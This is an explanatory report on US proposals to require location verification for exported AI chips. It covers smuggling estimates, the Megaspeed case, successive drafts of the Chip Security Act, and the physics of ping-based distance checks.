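# Location verification mandates for export-controlled AI chips

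## Why do lawmakers want to know where AI chips are?

Location verification means checking that an exported AI chip is still where its export authorisation allows it to be. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions still apply each time a chip is resold, but officials have no reliable way to track it. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced bills, including the Chip Security Act, that would make location checks a condition of export.

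The matter became a public scandal in late 2026, when House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, about sales to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Both parties were concerned. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

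### What the United States controls

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's two recent generations are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer, faster Blackwell, which includes the B200. Old chips stay useful for years, so a chip diverted in 2024 is still worth having. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that as of December 2025 Hopper chips were the main component of 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters.

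The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. It decides which goods need an export licence, rules on applications, and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The entries for AI hardware in its catalogue of controlled goods are 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

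Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying. Exporters need one to sell to China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, because the agency sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The agency says it fears that advanced computing power will help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

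Exporters can lawfully ship controlled chips if they get a licence. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that since January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal. An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be there lawfully.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not cover. Renting time on chips remotely is not diversion, though people often confuse the two. When a Chinese company rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips do not move, so a location check would find them where they should be. Such renting was generally lawful until the November 2026 rule required a licence for large volumes of it.

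### From designer to end user

Nvidia designs the H200 chip and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, so it may reach a foreign buyer without entering the United States, where customs officers could stop it. Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The builder may sell the finished server directly to a large customer or to one of a few big distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro. Distributors usually sell to resellers rather than end customers. These resellers are smaller firms scattered around the world, and they sell the servers to whoever will run them.

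Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe this chain and conclude that it isn't feasible to follow every chip's full paper trail through it. Up to the distributor, the firms are few and large, and an auditor can ask for their records. After that, many small companies subject to foreign law hold the records. US officials may need another government's help to see these documents, some of which will be forged.

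BIS also loses track of chips after they reach the customer, even if every sale up to that point was honest. It holds licence applications and export filings, but these show how much a customer has received over time, not what is on site today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log; only a special class of pre-approved data centres must keep one and report twice a year. A cloud company could take delivery of a thousand servers and secretly resell three hundred, and the export filings would still look in order. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

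Once a distributor or reseller has resold a chip, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens to it only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. But as Avellar and Grunewald explain, a "red flag", or warning sign about the buyer or the order, creates a duty to inquire, and a seller may not "self-blind" by arranging not to receive unwelcome information. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. BIS can fine these resellers on its own authority, but a criminal trial requires an indictment by the Justice Department and usually an extradition.

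A seller that has asked reasonable questions and seen no red flag has little legal reason to find out where its chips are two years later. Location checks would change that, because a report that a chip sold to a Malaysian customer was not in Malaysia would be hard not to treat as a red flag.

BIS also cannot easily track the chips itself. It finds diversion through trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' reports of their own violations and visits to foreign buyers. These methods have produced real cases, but the agency is small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put BIS's whole budget at $191 million. It estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The administration has asked for $450 million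 for the agency for fiscal year 2027.

### How many chips go astray

Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The figure now in circulation comes from *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tavenner says that, by "one estimate", smugglers took in over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the estimate, but it is almost certainly the one in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose median is 466,000 chips. The similar figure of 452,000 from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, measures something else.

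Chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and add up the results. By Epoch AI's figures, one B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about two and a half H100s. The difference between the number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents matters more each year, as smugglers move from older chips to Blackwells.

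| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% interval) | H100-equivalents, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The numbers in the table come from Epoch AI's tabulation of all three. CNAS itself rounds its median to 140,000 chips and gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

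Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used supply and demand to make two estimates of how much AI computing power had been diverted to China. For the supply estimate, it listed every public allegation of diversion from 2024 and 2025, in indictments and in the press, which together covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected diversion. For the demand estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The supply estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the demand estimate about 700,000. Combining thousands of random draws from both gave an overall estimate of roughly 660,000,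 which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The estimate depends mostly on how far the known cases are scaled up, and that factor is a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. (A footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60 per cent.) If 100,000 diverted chips are known, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent.

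Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. US prosecutors have charged people affiliated with Super Micro, a server builder, over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The Megaspeed case has led to no charges, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that the company diverted nothing.

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took the structure of its demand-side model and several of its inputs from CNAS. Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Super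 Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, though customs data do not show what the servers contained.

The evidence for large-scale diversion is about as strong as such evidence can be. The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants charged in six investigations under the current administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Huang acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The size of the problem is uncertain by a factor of five or more, and a working location check would narrow that range even if it stopped no shipments.

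### The Megaspeed case

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

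On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List. Officials did not have to prove diversion, and did not claim to have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Megaspeed maintains that it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

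Journalists reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by late 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the roughly 50,000 unaccounted for could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and no public document shows that they went to China. Mollman reported that Huang told senators Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections of its data centres, where Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia see inside some of the boxes.

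A separate allegation is that Megaspeed was really a Chinese shell company. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) relays a New York Times account that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company three weeks later, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was Singaporean on paper, its suppliers shipped billions of dollars of chips without a licence. If it was a Chinese shell company, those sales needed a licence, wherever the chips are now.

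Nvidia's defence closely follows the knowledge standard. Huang testified that the company sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. A spokesperson added that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time, nor the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Scott has demanded a list of all such letters since January 2025. Whether the defence holds will depend heavily on what the government told Nvidia and when.

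Resale also weakened the one firm step Nvidia took, its June 2025 block on Megaspeed. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after the block. He notes that after all the hearings, the public still does not know how many chips went to which data centres.

Working location checks would have partly answered that in 2025. Nvidia or BIS could have listed which of the 136,000 processors were still reporting from Malaysia and sent inspectors to look for the rest. The checks could not have revealed who owned Megaspeed or who was renting its machines. To find out who is using a chip and for what, Avellar and Grunewald propose separate tools, such as stricter background checks on buyers and audits of cloud providers.

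Congress wants location checks to help enforce US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. Under one proposal, a halt agreement, members would stop developing superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They might also supply chips only to one another. Members would need to know that chips sold within the group had stayed there, including chips held by governments with the resources to hide them.

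## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to mandate safeguards that reveal whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. Congress has not passed it. As of 5 December 2026, leaders in both chambers planned to include it in the annual defence bill but had not published the final text.

The original bills, introduced in May 2025, would have required a location check on every newly exported AI chip within 180 days. The latest public draft gives Commerce a year and allows an auditor's visit in place of a technical check. It also narrows the aim to establishing that a chip has not gone illegally to China or another "destination of concern".

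### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, with three other Republicans and four Democrats, including the physicist Bill Foster. The two texts are nearly identical, but the House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, assigns the bill's studies to Commerce alone, while the Senate text also gives the Secretary of Defense a role in them.

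Cotton presented the bill as a way to sell more chips safely. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, his office quoted him as saying that better security would let the country "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". According to the bill's preamble, if officials can detect smuggling, they can relax some controls and approve larger shipments to friendly countries.

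The bills cover chips in entry 3A090 of the control catalogue and computers in entry 4A090. They also cover equally powerful products listed under other headings, in entries 3A001.z and 4A003.z, and any later replacements for these entries. They apply to exports to every foreign country, so a chip bound for Japan would need a location check even though its seller needs no licence.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require sellers to fit every covered chip with a "chip security mechanism" that verifies its location. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard, so Commerce could choose among very different methods. But Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. A chipmaker could object that a method was not ready on that day, even if it was ready by the deadline.

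Sellers would have to fit the mechanism before exporting a chip, shipping it from one foreign country to another, or passing it to a new user within the same country. The requirement would not cover chips already running abroad until someone openly moved or resold them, so it would not help find chips smuggled into China in 2024.

The bills place a second duty on anyone who holds an export licence or other authorisation for the chips. Licence holders would have to report to BIS promptly if they obtained credible information of any of the following:

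- a chip is somewhere other than the place named in the licence application;
- a chip has gone to a different user;
- someone has tampered with a chip, or tried to disable or fool its location check.

Current law mostly concerns what a seller knew when it made the sale. Under this clause, a seller that learned of a diversion two years later and did not report it would also break the law. The clause appears not to cover sellers that needed no authorisation for the sale. Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore, where Megaspeed did business, needed none.

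Commerce would also have a year to study stronger mechanisms and report to Congress. The subjects go well beyond location and include ways to prevent tampering and "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is running). They also include ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off. For each method, Commerce would have to weigh the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the risk of new security holes, and estimate what an adversary would spend to defeat the method on a large scale.

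If the study found suitable mechanisms, Commerce would have to require them within two years of finishing it. From the second year to the fifth, the department would also review newly developed mechanisms annually and advise Congress on whether chips with them could be exported to more countries.

A separate enforcement clause in the Senate bill allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make licence holders supply the information. These powers would let Commerce build a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and authorised location.

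### How the House rewrote the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga filed a further revision, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), hoping to attach it to the defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares passages of the March text with the original. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience but quotes the clauses directly.

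| Provision | Bills of May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| On-site audits | No mention | One permitted mechanism | One permitted mechanism |
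| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report, within 180 days | Commerce must write a reporting rule, within one year | Commerce may write a reporting rule |
| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Power to require stronger mechanisms | Commerce must use it if it finds suitable ones | Commerce may use it | Commerce may use it |
| Record of locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

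Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. If so, it had an effect within two months of Huizenga introducing the bill, because the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, already allowed a year and listed on-site audits as an option. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited both technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry.

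The new definition of a chip security mechanism lists four kinds, and Commerce decides which to require:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a company, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) times a chip's replies to work out how far away the chip could be;
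- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone astray.

The timing check is the only technical method on the list. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls it the toughest of the named options. The Commerce Secretary could comply with the Act by requiring audits and no timing checks. The drafters also dropped the requirement that sellers fit the mechanism before export. That change makes sense if audits count, because nobody can audit a data centre's chips before they arrive.

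Rehman mainly objects to the audits being "periodic", because a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to fill the racks or move incriminating equipment out. The text does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations, but the definition does not oblige it to.

The second option mainly suits American cloud companies. A company based in the United States, or its subsidiary, could vouch for its chips if it certified that it had kept continuous and secure control over running, repairing and disposing of them. A large American cloud company could thus cover a data centre in Malaysia with paperwork. Commerce may also accept statements from any other company it considers reliable, but the amendment spells out the test of continuous control only for American companies and their subsidiaries. The bill calls these statements "attestations",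 but engineers use that word for a chip's own cryptographic proof of its identity.

The later texts also narrow what a mechanism must show, a change that has had less notice than the longer deadlines but may matter more. Under the May 2025 bills, the seller of a chip licensed for a data centre in Johor would have needed a way to verify the chip's location, and would have had to report the chip if it turned up in Bangkok. Under the later texts, the mechanism need only show whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines that as a country under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China, Russia and Iran, or any other country that Commerce names. A chip in Bangkok would pass this test, which is much easier to meet technically because a rough distance can rule out China without identifying a building. But officials could miss chips being collected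 at a transit point before the final leg of a smuggling route, and a change of user within the approved country would also go undetected.

The June amendment loosens the committee's text in other ways. The March version required Commerce to mandate mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version ties the requirement to what Commerce recommends in an earlier report to Congress, so the rule would be weak if Commerce recommended only modest measures. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require pings from a reseller's customer in Malaysia but accept a written statement from a cloud company in Britain.

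The amendment also narrows the list of products to those designed or marketed for data centres. That would exclude a gaming card powerful enough to fall under 3A090, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches. Manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs would not have to build in a mechanism.

Every year, Commerce would have to assess how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones. It could then waive any or all of the Act's requirements if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case. A Secretary could not easily meet these conditions by showing only that Nvidia had lost some sales.

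The June text is stronger than the original in one respect. To build its record of chips, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing them, whereas the 2025 bills covered only licence holders. This would include the small resellers whose paperwork BIS now struggles to obtain. Breaking any of the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, which allows prison terms of up to 20 years and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction.

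### Kill switches and geofencing

The May 2025 bills did not require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working or slow down outside a permitted area. But the bills did not disclaim these features, and they directed Commerce to study ways to change how stolen chips function.

The June amendment adds a disclaimer that nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The disclaimer also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity and location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The amendment drops workload verification and changes to functionality from the list of study topics, although Commerce could still examine "any other method" of preventing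 unauthorised use.

The disclaimer prevents the Act from being read as an order to Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to require one. Supporters of the bill overstate the clause when they read it as a ban. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety's rebuttal of the bill's critics, says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Commerce has discretion over whether to demand stronger mechanisms later, and a rule about what the Act directs does not clearly limit what it permits. A neighbouring clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement authority under export law, so the department could also try to make a kill switch a condition of a licence. Chipmakers also remain free to add one voluntarily.

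A company that objected to a demand for kill switches would have trouble suing, because the amendment carries over a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that shields most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review. The main obstacle would be political, since a Secretary who made that demand would be defying a Congress that had just expressed its disapproval of kill switches in writing.

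The clause does not change Commerce's ordinary enforcement tools. If a chip stopped responding to pings, or responded from the wrong place, the department could send inspectors, deny the buyer further licences, fine the seller or put the customer on the Entity List. The chip itself would keep working, so under this version of the Act a location check can expose smuggling and make the next shipment harder to get, but it cannot stop the use of chips already smuggled.

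### When the rules would take effect

If the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026, the last day for a December enactment, the latest dates allowed under the two public texts would be as follows.

| Step | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | No such step | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | No such step | 27 September 2027 |
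| First mechanisms become compulsory | 29 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Reporting of diversion and tampering begins | 29 June 2027 | 31 December 2027, if Commerce chooses |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030, if Commerce chooses |

The committee's March text gives the same dates as the June amendment for the last four steps, but it would have given Commerce no choice about the reporting rule. An earlier signature would make each date earlier by the same number of days. The June amendment also provides for three more annual assessments after the first. Commerce could require upgrades for up to two years after each assessment, so the last upgrades might arrive at the end of 2033.

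Commerce could act before these deadlines. Rehman urges American readers to press it to do so, noting that stronger mechanisms might otherwise not be mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. But the June schedule leaves little room to move faster in the first year, when Commerce would have to consult companies and experts, report to Congress, publish a draft rule and take comments. If it used all the time allowed for the draft, it would have 95 days left to finish the final rule.

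Delaying the first deadline by six months could allow a meaningful amount of additional smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were diverted in 2024 and 2025, or about 233,000 a year. If smuggling continued at that pace, around 120,000 more chips would be diverted during the delay. The estimate is very uncertain, and earlier checks would have caught only some of those chips.

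The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee's version, at about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Ten people would be a small staff for following up alarms from hundreds of thousands of chips, even if most of the checking were automated.

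The same estimate puts the cost to private firms that need no licence below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a burden on business as significant. The estimate is of little use for judging what location checks would cost Nvidia, because the Congressional Budget Office left out the cost of anything that Commerce might require of licence holders. No exporter has a right to a licence, so the law does not class licence conditions as mandates. The office counted only the cost of answering requests for information, which it expected firms to have readily available.

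### Where the bill stands

Neither chamber has passed the Chip Security Act as a separate bill. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century. A controversial measure included in it therefore has a good chance of becoming law.

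Huizenga first tried this in 2025, with the discussion draft *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but the Act did not become law that year. Supporters got another chance with the fiscal 2027 defence bill. On 30 June 2026, two days after the date on Huizenga's new amendment, the House rejected the terms of debate for a group of bills that included the defence bill by 224 votes to 198, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8595* (2026). The House later passed its defence bill. As of mid-October, the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compares the two texts.

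The chip bills had their best chance in the Senate. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the managers of the Senate's defence bill would add the Chip Security Act and two related bills in a package of amendments. In August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, had written to House leaders demanding that they pass all three bills.

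One of the two companions, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict China's access to the equipment it needs to make its own advanced chips. A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their tips about chip smuggling.

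The AI Overwatch Act would make the results of location checks easier to act on. If a location check places an H200 in Shanghai, an investigator still has to check for a licence. During a flat ban, the presence of a newly exported Blackwell chip in Shanghai would itself be evidence of a violation.

Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee has had Cotton's bill since May 2025, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Faisal adds that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. Bloomberg expected the text within days.

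Both chambers must still vote on that text, and the president must sign it. Until the leaders publish it, outsiders cannot know whether it keeps the committee's wording, Huizenga's June wording or a new compromise. The first things to check are whether Commerce must write a reporting rule or may choose not to, and whether a chip has to be in its approved location or only has to be outside a destination of concern.

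### What the administration has done without Congress

The administration endorsed the idea of location checks before Congress acted on it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that Commerce, the National Security Council and the White House science office work with industry to "explore" using location-verification features on advanced chips. The stated purpose was to ensure the chips were not in countries of concern, which is close to the test that the House committee later adopted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, has said that the Act would carry out the plan by "implementing location verification", though the plan recommended only exploring it and set no deadline.

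The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead relied on licences in its interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, without waiting for the usual round of public comment. BIS would normally write such a rule itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing and direction to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

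The BIS interim final rule covers remote rental of chips, which location checks cannot detect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that controlled chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

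The other half of the rule, the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, creates many more licence holders, each of whom would have had to report diversion and tampering under the May 2025 text of the Act. The requirement also lets BIS attach conditions to the licences it grants, so it could make regular location checks a condition of selling chips to a Malaysian cloud company without waiting for Congress. It could not do the same for a Japanese buyer, or for a qualifying American company's data centre in Malaysia, unless it first extended the licence requirement to them.

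## How can signal delay show where a chip is?

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 2 milliseconds (ms) of sending it a message, the chip is at most 300 km from the server, whatever location its owner reports. Ping-based location verification applies this limit to AI chips. Unlike GPS, it doesn't need a satellite signal, which rarely reaches the inside of a data centre.

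A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow one may mean that the chip is distant, the network is congested or the owner is stalling. The method therefore works well for a chip that is close to a landmark server and far from China, but poorly for one near the Chinese border.

### From reply time to distance

A landmark's operator knows exactly where the server stands. A check takes four steps:

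1. The landmark sends the chip a long random number, called the challenge, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The challenge must be unpredictable, because if the owner could guess it, the chip could reply before the challenge arrived and appear closer than it was. The landmark's clock does all the timing, so nobody has to trust a clock the owner controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that precise timekeeping on the chip would create its own security problems.

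The distance limit follows from simple arithmetic. The signal has to cover the distance d twice, out and back, so at speed v it spends at least 2d/v travelling. The chip also needs some time to produce its answer. If t is the shortest time in which it could do so, the round-trip time (RTT) is at least 2d/v + t. Rearranging gives:

**d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2**

The outward and return routes can differ without affecting the result, because neither can be shorter than the straight line. If the landmark's operator sets t to 5 ms for a chip that can answer in 1 ms, the formula subtracts too much and a distant chip can pass as a near one. Setting t to zero is always safe, but it makes the limit looser.

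The choice of v matters just as much. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round trip allows 150 km of distance. In optical fibre it travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives 100 km. Most internet traffic travels through fibre, so 100 km is the realistic figure for an honest owner. But signals on radio and laser links through air or space travel at close to the vacuum speed, so an owner with such a link could keep the chip farther away than the fibre figure allows, and only the vacuum figure is a safe limit for any equipment.

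Using the vacuum speed gives certainty but makes the test harder to pass. IAPS tried both speeds on real ping times and found that, at the vacuum speed, a landmark would often fail to clear chips that really were close by, perhaps more than half the time, because their replies were genuine but too slow.

### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, is allowed to hold a chip. A landmark in Singapore challenges the chip and gets a valid reply in 2 ms. With t set to zero, the strict limit on the chip's distance from the landmark is 300 km, and the fibre limit is 200 km.

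The Chinese mainland is about 2,200 km from Singapore. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,970 km away. (China also occupies some closer, small reefs in the South China Sea.) The reply therefore rules out mainland China by a wide margin. Any reply within 13 ms would do so, because a signal could not make the round trip even to Hainan in that time.

The same reply rules out Bangkok, which is more than 1,400 km from Singapore. It does not show that the chip is in Johor, because a 300 km circle also covers Singapore, part of Sumatra and most of southern Malaysia, about as far as Kuala Lumpur. This result would satisfy the destination-of-concern test in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, but it would not confirm that the chip is still in the right building.

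Now suppose the authorised site is in Lạng Sơn, a Vietnamese city about 15 km from the Chinese border. Lạng Sơn is farther from Singapore than Hainan is, so even the fastest possible reply to the Singapore landmark would leave part of China inside the circle. With a landmark in Lạng Sơn itself, a 2 ms reply would again give a 300 km circle, which would include Nanning, a Chinese city with millions of inhabitants. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive within 0.1 ms, and the network equipment and the chip would probably take longer than that. Someone would therefore have to inspect the site in person.

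Lạng Sơn is an extreme case, but some larger places have a milder form of the problem. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a reply within about two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

### The time a chip takes to answer

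These examples ignored the time the chip spends computing its signature. The landmark could subtract even a long computation time if it were always the same, but variation in that time widens the limit.

Suppose a chip takes between 1 and 11 ms to sign a challenge. The landmark can subtract only 1 ms from the total time it records, because a smuggler's chip might sign that quickly. If the signal spends 2 ms on the network, the total is between 3 and 13 ms, and the landmark must treat between 2 and 12 ms of it as travel time. The strict limit on the chip's distance then ranges from 300 km to 1,800 km, even though the chip has not moved. At any distance, 10 ms of uncertainty in signing time can add as much as 1,500 km to the limit at the vacuum speed of light, or 1,000 km at the speed of light in fibre.

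| Landmark | Time counted as travel | Strict limit (vacuum) | Fibre limit | Nearest large part of China | Does the strict limit rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | 1,970 km | Yes |
| Singapore | 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | 1,970 km | Yes, narrowly |
| Singapore | 14 ms | 2,100 km | 1,400 km | 1,970 km | No |
| Lạng Sơn | 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | 15 km | No |

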